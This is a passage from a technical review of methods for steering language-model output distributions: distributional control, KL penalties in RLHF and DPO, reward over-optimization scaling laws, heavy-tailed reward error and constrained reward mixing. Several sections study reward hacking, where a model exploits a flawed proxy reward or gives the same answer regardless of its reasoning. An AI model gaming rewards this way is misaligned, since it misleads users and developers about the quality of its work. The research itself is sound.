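The competing methods cannot express rates between 0% and 100%, so only distributional control could be tested on them. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 7% of the biographies the model then wrote were about women, and they set a target of 50%. They also set target rates for four professions, and combined the 50% target with a requirement that every biography be about someone in one particular profession.

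| Requirement | Before | Required | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions together: art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| – science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| – business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| – sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Women, with every text about sports | 7.4% / 17.5% | 50% / 100% | 31.9% / 92.9% |
| Women, with every text about science | 7.4% / 1.2% | 50% / 100% | 28.8% / 74.7% |

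The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model was so small, but its failures are still instructive. The rate of every behaviour moved in the right direction, but the rarest behaviours fell furthest short of their target rates.

Part of the shortfall may come from the target distribution that λ defines. The program stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01. With a single requirement, that allows a miss of 10 percentage points, so the target behind the 36.7% result may itself have contained only 40% women. The estimate of λ was also unreliable for rare combinations. About 240 of the 20,000 sampled biographies would have been of scientists. If women made up 7% of those too, the weights for female scientists were based on fewer than 20 texts.

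However, the tolerance can't explain the science result. The misses there were 21 and 25 points, and their squares add up to 0.11, eleven times the limit. Most of that gap probably arose in training.

A separate test supports this. Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2 small, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of them in the ordinary way. When the model fitted held-out texts best, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. Further training raised the rate but made the model memorize its examples. The training texts were true samples from the target, so neither λ nor the weighting could have caused the shortfall. A larger collection might have helped, but the test shows that a network may not learn a target even when it is specified correctly.

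The developers' counting method added further uncertainty. They determined a biography's gender from its pronouns. One generated biography calls its subject "an american actress" and then "he", so it would be counted as male. They also measured the starting rate with a sampling method that keeps only the most likely words, up to 90% of the probability at each step. When "he" has a probability of 92%, this method never produces "she". The rate therefore depends on both the model and the sampling method, and annotators should state which sampling method their figures assume.

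### Closing the gap by rejecting samples

Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023), in *disco*, turned distributional control into a software library and added a remedy for imperfect training. After the model π has learned what it can, the program draws a text from it and keeps the text with probability

min(1, P(y) / (k π(y)))

Texts that π produces too often are more likely to be rejected. A larger constant k brings the remaining texts closer to the target but leaves fewer of them.

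They repeated the "amazing" test on GPT-2 small. After training, 57% of the samples contained the word and the model was 1.47 nats from the target. Samples without the word account for ln(1/0.57), or 0.56 nats, of that distance. The other 0.91 nats come from the wrong mix among samples that contain it, so discarding the samples without it would not have been enough. With rejection sampling, every accepted sample contained the word and the distance fell to 0.08 nats, but the method accepted only one sample in ten.

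In the same experiment, training with small batches produced a respectable share of texts with "amazing", but the distance from the target grew so large that Kruszewski and colleagues took it as a sign that the model had degraded. A developer who tracked only the share of texts with the word would have missed that sign.

The library also handles models that respond to a prompt. It averages the feature over a collection of prompts and finds one λ for all of them. Suppose half the questions about medicines get a warning 70% of the time and the other half 10%, for an overall rate of 40%. Raising the overall rate to 80% requires multiplying the odds of a warning by about 15, which moves the two halves to roughly 97% and 63%. The constraint holds for the mix of questions used in training, and a different mix would give a different overall rate.

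Kruszewski and colleagues tested expectation constraints on two language models. They required summaries by T5-small to name at least four people, places or organizations, all of which had to appear in the source. The share of names that appeared in the source rose from 91% to 94%. With BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot, they aimed for average scores of 0.8 on four personality traits, as judged by a classifier. In one case after training, the chatbot was asked about the best advice it had ever received and replied, "Human beings do not belong to a single continent". This reply scored at least 0.84 on two of the traits but did not answer the question.

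### Posterior regularization at 8 billion parameters

Work on larger models has mostly kept the idea of PR but replaced the calculation. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) describes training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, about 60 to 70 times the size of GPT-2 small. The hidden variable in the method is a short written principle for improving a first draft, such as "directness".

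In each round, the model receives a draft and a reference answer, proposes principles, and rewrites the draft according to each one. The program keeps the rewrite that shares the most wording with the reference, if it improves on the draft, and then fine-tunes the model on the draft, the principle and the rewrite. This is expectation maximization with sampled guesses. It yields thousands of principles, too many for a person to review, so Ramji and colleagues group similar ones and choose a representative for each group. As a PR constraint, this requires all principles other than the representatives to have an average frequency of zero.

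They judged it impractical to solve for the multipliers in a deep network, so they instead replace each principle in the training data with the representative of its group. This gives a short list, but with different probabilities from the projection. Suppose group A's representative has a probability of 10% and its other members have 30% in total, while group B's representative has 30% and its other members have 30% in total. The projection deletes the other members and rescales, which gives A 25% and B 75%. Replacement gives A 40% and B 60%. Replacement may well be the better choice for this purpose, since it preserves how often each kind of principle is useful.

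Training with the shorter, grouped list of principles worked about as well as training with the full list. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a standard model, Llama-3.1-8B won 26.9% of comparisons before training, 33.4% after training with all the principles, and 34.9% with the grouped ones. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 30.4%, 40.2% and 39.9%. The experiment is good evidence for the grouping, but it did not test intermediate rates such as 80%, because every required average was zero.

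### Matching stated proportions

Recent work on required proportions comes largely from people who use language models to imitate survey respondents and need the models' answers to vary as human answers do. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares asking a model to state the percentages of an opinion distribution with looking at the probabilities with which it would give each answer. It reports that the stated percentages match the shape of human opinion better, while the answer probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options. A developer who checks a model by asking for its percentages may therefore not learn how its answers are actually distributed.

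In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it for one toss. The model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. The best training-free method they tried removed only 19% of this kind of error.

They corrected it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A reward for the proportions of the whole group fails here, because every answer gets the same score and none is above average. Arabi and colleagues instead give each answer the reward

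2 × (target share of its type − share of that type among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 80% warnings and 4 of 10 sampled answers contain one. An answer with a warning gets a reward of 2 × (0.8 − 3/9) = 0.93, and one without gets 2 × (0.2 − 5/9) = −0.71, where the fractions are shares among the other nine answers. Before GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the expected update follows the gradient of the squared differences between the model's shares and the target shares, which is the squared penalty of generalized expectation criteria with one constraint feature per type of answer. Unlike a fixed reward for warnings, this reward changes sign when the model exceeds the target share.

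Training took one to three GPU-hours and lowered the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high. The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a simpler version of the reward that gives 1 to types the group has too few of and 0 to types it has too many of. Arabi and colleagues prove that a similar reward, which depends only on the direction of the error, can't steer very rare outcomes to different target rates.

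For national surveys, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) compares plain GRPO with a version adapted to rewards that depend on the whole group. The adapted version had lower error at every checkpoint and with every random seed. The paper also compares the two at equal distances from the base model, a sensible check, since moving further from the base model could by itself lower a method's error.

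If a survey supplies the full distribution of answers to each question, a developer can train a model on the percentages directly. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using Llama-3.2 1B and about 1,500 questions from the Pew Research Center. In one question, 53.8% of respondents call education spending a top priority and 34.0% call it important but not a top priority. Jo measured error by how far the model's probability has to move along the scale of options to match the public's answers. On questions the model hadn't seen, average error fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. A single adjustment to the randomness of all the answers only reduced it to 0.17, because that can't correct a model that ranks the options in the wrong order.

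Such training fixes every probability for the questions in the survey, so the base model does not affect those probabilities. The base model still determines behaviour on other prompts, and Jo found the side effects hard to predict. For example, a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

Jo treats the required proportions as exact, as do Arabi and colleagues. This is right when the instructions specify a coin's bias, but a survey percentage has sampling error and may not be the right target for a model's behaviour. Neither method includes slack in the constraint to allow for either problem.

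*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song et al., 2026) compares several training methods using Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows the results on a similar set of Pew questions. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero for a perfect match.

| Training | Error, 2B model | Error, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 0.060 |
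| Reward for giving the same answer as one respondent | 0.104 | 0.182 |
| Direct training on the proportions | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.027 | 0.020 |

Rewarding agreement with individual respondents made both models worse than no training. If 60% of people choose A, a model that always answers A is rewarded 60% of the time, while one that answers A in 60% of cases is rewarded only 52% of the time. The method therefore does not preserve the proportions of people's answers, even though each respondent answers honestly.

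Li and colleagues also point out that the same proportion can describe two different populations. When a painting makes half its viewers content and half sad, the viewers may belong to two groups with settled reactions, or each of them may be torn. Their method has the model list the beliefs people might hold, estimate how common each is, and predict the answers of those who hold it. During training, each real answer counts mainly toward the beliefs that best explain it. The method omits the usual KL penalty because the base model gives a single pooled distribution, so the penalty would pull the lists back toward one belief.

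The lists can still be wrong. For one painting of a ruined city, the trained model predicted that 41% of Arabic-speaking viewers would choose awe, but 80% had. It also assigned 37% to a belief that leads to sadness, which none of them had chosen.

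## KL penalties in preference optimization

In preference optimization, the KL penalty that Li and colleagues left out is meant to keep the model's outputs where the reward model is accurate. On this account, the penalty is a defence against unreliable annotators, and its effectiveness depends on how it changes the model's distribution.

### The optimum

Let p be the base model, π the model in training and r the reward. The objective is

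E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ p)

Writing out both averages and collecting them under one logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

Now define

π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective becomes

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So the best possible model is π*, the base model with each answer reweighted by exp(r/β).

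The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form as the projection in posterior regularization (PR), with r/β in place of the multiplier times the constraint feature. But the projection finds the multiplier that meets a target, whereas here the developer chooses β, which then determines how often the feature appears. With a reward of 1 for each answer that contains a dosage warning, the rate of warnings moves from 40% to the panel's 80% only if β is about 0.56. At β = 0.1, the odds of a warning grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and nearly every answer contains one.

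### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, a model maximizes average reward by putting all the probability on the single text with the highest reward, or sharing it among several that tie. They stress that this collapse would happen even if the search worked well and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that people would not want a model that could write only one thing. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but a model that keeps a full distribution can still show how uncertain it is.

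With the penalty, the optimum resembles Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. The analogy is most literal when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose 20% of the base model's answers are risky, and a classifier gives safe answers a 0.9 probability of being safe and risky answers a 0.1 probability. If the reward is the log of that probability and β = 1, sampling from the posterior is equivalent to sampling answers from the base model and keeping each with the probability the classifier assigns. The risky share falls from 20% to 0.02/(0.72 + 0.02), or 2.7%.

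At β = 0.5, the weights become 0.81 and 0.01, and the risky share falls to 0.3%. A second, independent classifier with identical verdicts would have produced the same result, so halving β counts the same evidence twice. In ordinary Bayesian inference, evidence gets stronger as observations accumulate, but β doesn't change with the number of judgements behind the reward model unless the developer changes it.

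Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing what distribution the model should have should be kept separate from choosing how to train a network to approximate it. Either choice can go wrong without the other. They also argue that distribution matching explains the success of the standard recipe better than reward maximization does, since reward maximization alone leads to degenerate text, while distributional control works well without maximizing reward. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the standard recipe as a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

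Korbak and colleagues admit that their account takes the reward as given, although a reward model only approximates what people want. In the studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another 68% to 72% of the time and with researchers 63% to 77% of the time, so there may be no single correct reward to approximate. They also acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing β.

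### How DPO uses beta

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum built into its loss. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / p(y) ) + β ln Z

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator's choice depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the unknown Z cancels. The difference is

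gap = β ln( π(preferred) / p(preferred) ) − β ln( π(rejected) / p(rejected) )

and the loss for each pair is ln(1 + exp(−gap)). Minimizing it fits a reward model and finds that reward model's optimum in one step, because the language model's own probabilities define the reward.

β determines how far a given level of agreement among annotators moves the model. If they prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the fitted reward gap is 1, and the ratio between the two answers' probabilities grows by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the annotators are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no positive β limits how far the model moves. When a dataset contains only one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and only the length of training and what the model must learn from other pairs limit how far it moves.

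The gradient also gives mislabelled pairs a large influence. Each pair's weight is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(gap)), so pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But if the model has correctly learned to favour one answer by a gap of 3, a correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.05, while a mistaken label has a weight of 0.95, unless the developer uses a loss corrected for label noise.

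### One beta for every annotator

Suppose the reward is the sum of two annotators' scores. A sound annotator gives 1 point for a dosage warning. A poor one gives 1 point for telling readers that they don't need to see a doctor, which 10% of the base model's answers do, whether or not they contain a warning. The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r_sound(y)/β) · exp(r_poor(y)/β)

and β divides both scores alike.

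| β | Answers with a warning | Answers with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 15% |
| 1 | 64% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 86% |

No row has both many warnings and little false reassurance. A larger β reduces how far the model shifts toward everything the annotators reward, including the good advice. To trust one annotator more than the other, the developer has to change the annotators' weights in the sum, which requires knowing which annotator is unreliable.

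The penalty does distinguish between behaviours in one way, by how rare they are under the base model. Making a behaviour universal gives a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of its probability under the base model, if nothing else changes. For false reassurance, that is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. For nonsense that the base model writes once in a million answers, it is 13.8 nats. The penalty therefore guards reasonably well against a reward model that overrates gibberish, but only weakly against annotators who overrate something the base model already does fairly often.

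The KL penalty also preserves the base model's faults, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, as they do in a projection. If 5% of the base model's warnings give the wrong dose and neither annotator notices, 5% still do after training, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.5 there are about twice as many warnings, so about twice as many answers contain a wrong dose. Training can also fail to produce good answers that the base model almost never writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that language models rarely give a word exactly zero probability, but that the probability of a whole text can be astronomically small.

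### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

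They used two methods of optimization: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Having fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), Gao and colleagues used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the prediction held. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

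"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. According to the paper, this result may depend on the training settings, but all its other experiments used no penalty. The paper also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL budget that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

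DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and its relatives, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

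Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and prove that no method can improve the average reward by more than

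s · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2fM) ) )

K is the KL divergence from the base model, M is the number of comparisons, and f is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit that K places on the gain follows from a standard inequality, which bounds the gain by K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives a bound of s√(2K).

The formula suggests that the budget K should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks fitting the proxy's errors. If f is 1%, then 600 comparisons support a budget of about 2.6 nats and a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations. With 500 times as much data, or 300,000 comparisons, the budget rises to 8.7 nats and the maximum gain less than doubles, to 4.2 standard deviations.

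Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They chose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, either by best-of-n or by reweighting the answers with exp(r/β). For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, √(ln M) fitted the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992. M and √M fitted much worse (0.571 and 0.803), but ln M did nearly as well (0.990), and the two logarithmic fits could be distinguished statistically only with the larger proxies. In further runs, they sampled each label with a probability that depended on the gap in gold reward, so that a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit.

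In both of these gold-model studies, the annotator is also the final judge. The proxies err because they learned imperfectly from the gold model, and the added noise is random. If the gold model had a systematic fault, such as favouring false reassurance, a proxy that reproduced the fault would score well. The budget rule therefore protects against having too little data from a sound annotator, but not against a biased annotator, because more data from that annotator would raise the recommended budget.

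### When the reward's error has a heavy tail

The fall in the gold score must come from errors in the proxy that are not normally distributed or that depend on the true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent error, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the true reward. If the reward and the error have equal variance, the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy score.

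Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine both possibilities. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Financial returns are a familiar example. Their argument has four steps:

1. If the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, some other distribution has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base model as small as one likes.
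2. The same holds for language models, because adding a token to a text has a certain outcome and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore build a model that produces the distribution in step 1.
3. If V has a light tail, its average can't rise much when the KL divergence is small, and the possible rise shrinks to zero along with the divergence.
4. So if V has a light tail and X makes U heavy-tailed, there are models with enormous rewards, almost no divergence from the base model, and no more true value than the base model.

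The argument depends most on step 1, which this example illustrates. Suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds x is 1/x³, so rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1%, and scaling down the others in proportion, adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), both changes produce a divergence of about 10 nats, because extreme rewards are much rarer to begin with.

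The formula for the optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z, the base model's average of exp(U/β), is then infinite at every β. Training therefore has no best model to approach.

This result shows that such models exist but not that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. Reassuringly, they also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimum grows without bound as β approaches zero.

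They examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, which indicates a light tail, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. A developer can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, as a yes-or-no score does. However, this creates a new error when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

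The weaker premise is that a reward model's errors are independent of the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not, because reward models with light tails still suffer over-optimization. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of V but is large only for middling answers. Almost all answers with extremely high scores are then middling ones whose errors inflated their scores, so selecting harder on the score eventually gains nothing, even though the score is unbiased at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked.

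### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far to trust a reward model. Suppose the base model gives an answer one time in 1,000. A thousand comparisons of two answers each would include it about twice, so its estimated reward is little better than a guess. If the tuned model always gives that answer, its KL divergence from the base model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A penalty based on π/p, the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's, would be 1,000.

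They define the coverage of a model π as

C = E_π[ π(y)/p(y) ]

which equals the chi-squared divergence from the base model apart from a constant shift and scale. They show that a reward model's average error on the new model's answers is at most about √C times its typical error on the base model's answers. Charging for C therefore charges for how wrong the reward may be, and KL divergence has no such property. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of up to 22,000, whereas the chi-squared penalty limits the growth to a factor of about 11.

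The resulting method, χPO, replaces ln(π/p) in the DPO loss with π/p + ln(π/p) and clips extreme gaps. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, which would invalidate DPO's rearrangement. With β chosen well, the guarantee is that χPO falls short of any rival model by at most an amount proportional to

√( C_rival / n )

where n is the number of comparisons and C_rival is the coverage of that rival. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any model in the class, even when the rival is close to the base model.

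One example from Huang and colleagues has four possible answers. The base model gives answer A half the time, B and C 5% of the time each, and D the remaining 40%. A is worth 0.5, B is worth 1, and C and D are worth nothing. The reward model is fitted to ten comparisons that happen to include neither B nor C, and it swaps their values. At β = 0.1, DPO puts 94% of its probability on the worthless C, and the average true value falls from 0.30 under the base model to 0.03. With the same reward model and β, χPO puts 26% on C and 72% on A, and the average rises to 0.36. Raising β to 0.5 would increase DPO's average to 0.33 here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no β prevents DPO from failing.

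They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to a baseline's.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO (top row), the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. A poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO far less than DPO, although four passes at β = 0.05 still hurt χPO.

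The guarantee assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for one true reward, that the class of models includes the optimum, and that the rewards implied by the models are bounded. Its constant factor also grows exponentially with the range of the reward. If annotators consistently prefer false reassurance, false reassurance counts as part of the true reward, and χPO will learn it reliably. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee if annotators' preferences don't come from a single reward, as when a panel prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

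### What current recipes do

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, among open-weight models released in 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty while Kimi K2 kept it.

Much of the change comes from using different rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so there is less annotator error to guard against. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists other purposes the penalty still serves there, such as keeping the model's language from drifting and preserving earlier skills. It adds that the results can depend on how a developer estimates the divergence, the coefficient, and whether the penalty is part of the reward or the loss.

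The main argument for dropping the penalty is that it hinders the discovery of new ways of reasoning. *CARE-RFT* (2026) observes that these may depend on tokens that are very unlikely under the base model, where the penalty grows without limit. Models trained without the penalty improved more on MATH, a set of competition problems, but those trained with it kept their factual accuracy, and their stated confidence remained a better guide to whether they were right. Dropping the penalty may therefore make a model more skilled but less reliable on other questions.

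Other recipes weaken the penalty by moving the reference point. In a reference reset, the developer periodically makes the current model the new reference, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each stage of training but not its total distance from the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* reports that using a smaller β from the start doesn't reproduce the benefit of resetting. The method it proposes, which penalizes large gradients instead of distance, did better than keeping or removing the KL penalty, both with human preferences and in mathematics.

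*ARMOR* (2026) tested the KL penalty at the stage where over-optimization sets in, using the best model so far as the reference. At β = 0.1, the model improved briefly and then became unstable. At β = 1, the penalty suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones. *ARMOR* attributes the failure to the direction of the divergence, which penalizes a model for writing what the reference seldom writes, but hardly penalizes it for abandoning what the reference often writes. For example, if the reference uses ten lines of reasoning equally often and the model settles on one of them as a shortcut, the KL divergence is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

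The penalty's limits are clearest when the model is its own annotator. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained two code-writing models with rewards for certainty in their own output, measured in four ways. Without a KL penalty, answers grew shorter and less varied during training. In the smaller model, adding the penalty delayed this collapse under all four measures but didn't prevent it.

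*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) explains a similar failure when a model is rewarded for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. The KL penalty adds up over every token, but the reward depends only on the final answer. Raising the probability of one final answer from 1% to 99% adds 4.5 nats to the penalty, whereas changing each of 500 reasoning tokens by 0.05 nats adds 25. The model can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving its reasoning unchanged and always giving the same answer, whether or not the reasoning supports it.

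## Mixing rewards or requiring levels

The KL penalty uses the same coefficient, β, for every annotator, so a developer who trusts some annotators more than others has to treat their scores differently. There are two common ways to do this. In reward mixing, the developer gives each annotator's score a fixed weight and trains the model to maximize the weighted sum. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this the dominant practical workaround when a model has to serve several rewards. The developer can instead require a level, training the model to maximize a main reward r on condition that another annotator's score φ averages at least b.

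mixing: maximize E_π[r] + w E_π[φ] − β KL(π ‖ p)

level: maximize E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ p), subject to E_π[φ] ≥ b

### One weight, three base models

Let φ be 1 for an answer with a dosage warning and 0 otherwise, set β to 1, and suppose for now that r is the same for every answer. A weight of 1.79 multiplies the odds of a warning by 6, which raises the base model's warning rate from 40% to the panel's 80%. But developers often replace their base models, and the same weight produces a different warning rate with each one.

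| Base model's warning rate | After a weight of 1.79 | After requiring 80% | Multiplier that the level needs | After charging 1.79 for shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 80% | 4.33 | 24% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 1.79 | 80% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 0 | 90% |

The fixed weight leaves the 5% model far short of 80% and needlessly raises the 90% model to 98%. The required level raises the 5% model to 80% and leaves the 90% model unchanged, but it moves the 5% model 1.9 nats from where it started, about nine times as far as the fixed weight does. If the panel's figure is wrong, a strict level reproduces the full error, however far the base model has to move.

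The last column shows charged slack. The developer subtracts σ for each unit of shortfall:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ p) − σ max(0, b − E_π[φ])

Charged slack mixes rewards with a weight of σ below the level b and a weight of zero above it. Raising b to 100% turns it into ordinary reward mixing, and making σ very large turns it into a strict requirement. With σ at 1.79, it treats the 5% model as the fixed weight does and the 90% model as the required level does.

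### Each attainable level corresponds to a weight

The two methods are more closely related than the table suggests. To solve the problem with a required level, add a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to form the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ p) + λ( E_π[φ] − b )

For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so maximizing L over models is reward mixing with a weight of λ. The best model is

π_λ(y) = p(y) exp( (r(y) + λφ(y))/β ) / Z

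As λ grows, the average of φ under this model rises with slope Var(φ)/β, where Var(φ) is the variance of φ. For warnings, this slope is positive as long as some answers have a warning and some don't. The share of answers with a warning therefore rises continuously from its value at λ = 0 toward 100%, and exactly one value of λ produces each level in between.

The model with that weight, π_λ, is also the best one that meets the level. No model scores higher than π_λ on L. The last term of L is zero for π_λ, which meets the level exactly, and zero or more for any other model that meets it. So no other model that meets the level can score higher on the rest of L, which is the objective we care about. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the result for several constraints at once. It holds over all distributions,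 provided that at least one of them exceeds every level.

Without the KL penalty, no weight would reliably lead training to an 80% warning rate. If the main reward gave 1 point for leaving the warning out, a weight below 1 would produce no warnings and a weight above 1 would produce a warning every time. Even at exactly 1, the correct weight, every warning rate would earn the same reward, so nothing would move training towards 80%.

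Requiring a level is thus a way of choosing a weight. The weight depends on the base model, as the table shows, and also on the other rewards. If a second annotator likes short answers and takes 1 point off every answer with a warning, reaching the required level of 80% takes a weight of 2.79. A developer who kept the old weight of 1.79 would get warnings in only 60% of answers.

There are two main ways to find the weight. The usual one alternates between training the model and adjusting the multiplier:

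λ ← max( 0, λ + η(b − measured average of φ) )

η is the step size. The multiplier rises while the model falls short and drops back once it exceeds the level. *LACONIC* (2026) uses this update, with the sign reversed, to keep the average length of answers within a budget. The floor at zero is easy to overlook. Without it, "at least 80%" becomes "exactly 80%", and training would pull the 90% model down. Huang, Li and colleagues point out this omission in an earlier method.

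They themselves calculate the weight before any training, by minimizing

D(λ) = β ln E_p[ exp( (r + λ(φ − b))/β ) ]

averaged over prompts. Its slope is the amount by which π_λ exceeds the level, so the minimum lies where the model meets the level exactly, or at zero if the level is already met there. Only the base model's answers enter the formula, so one batch of scored samples serves for every λ, as in distributional control. The developer then trains the language model once, with the weight fixed.

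*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses logarithmic barriers instead. A barrier adds a term such as μ ln(E_π[φ] − b) to the objective. This term falls without limit as the rate E_π[φ] approaches the level b from above. It acts like a weight of μ/(E_π[φ] − b) on φ. With μ = 0.01, the weight is 0.2 when the rate is 5 percentage points above the level and 1 when it is 1 point above. In this basic form, the model has to start above the level.

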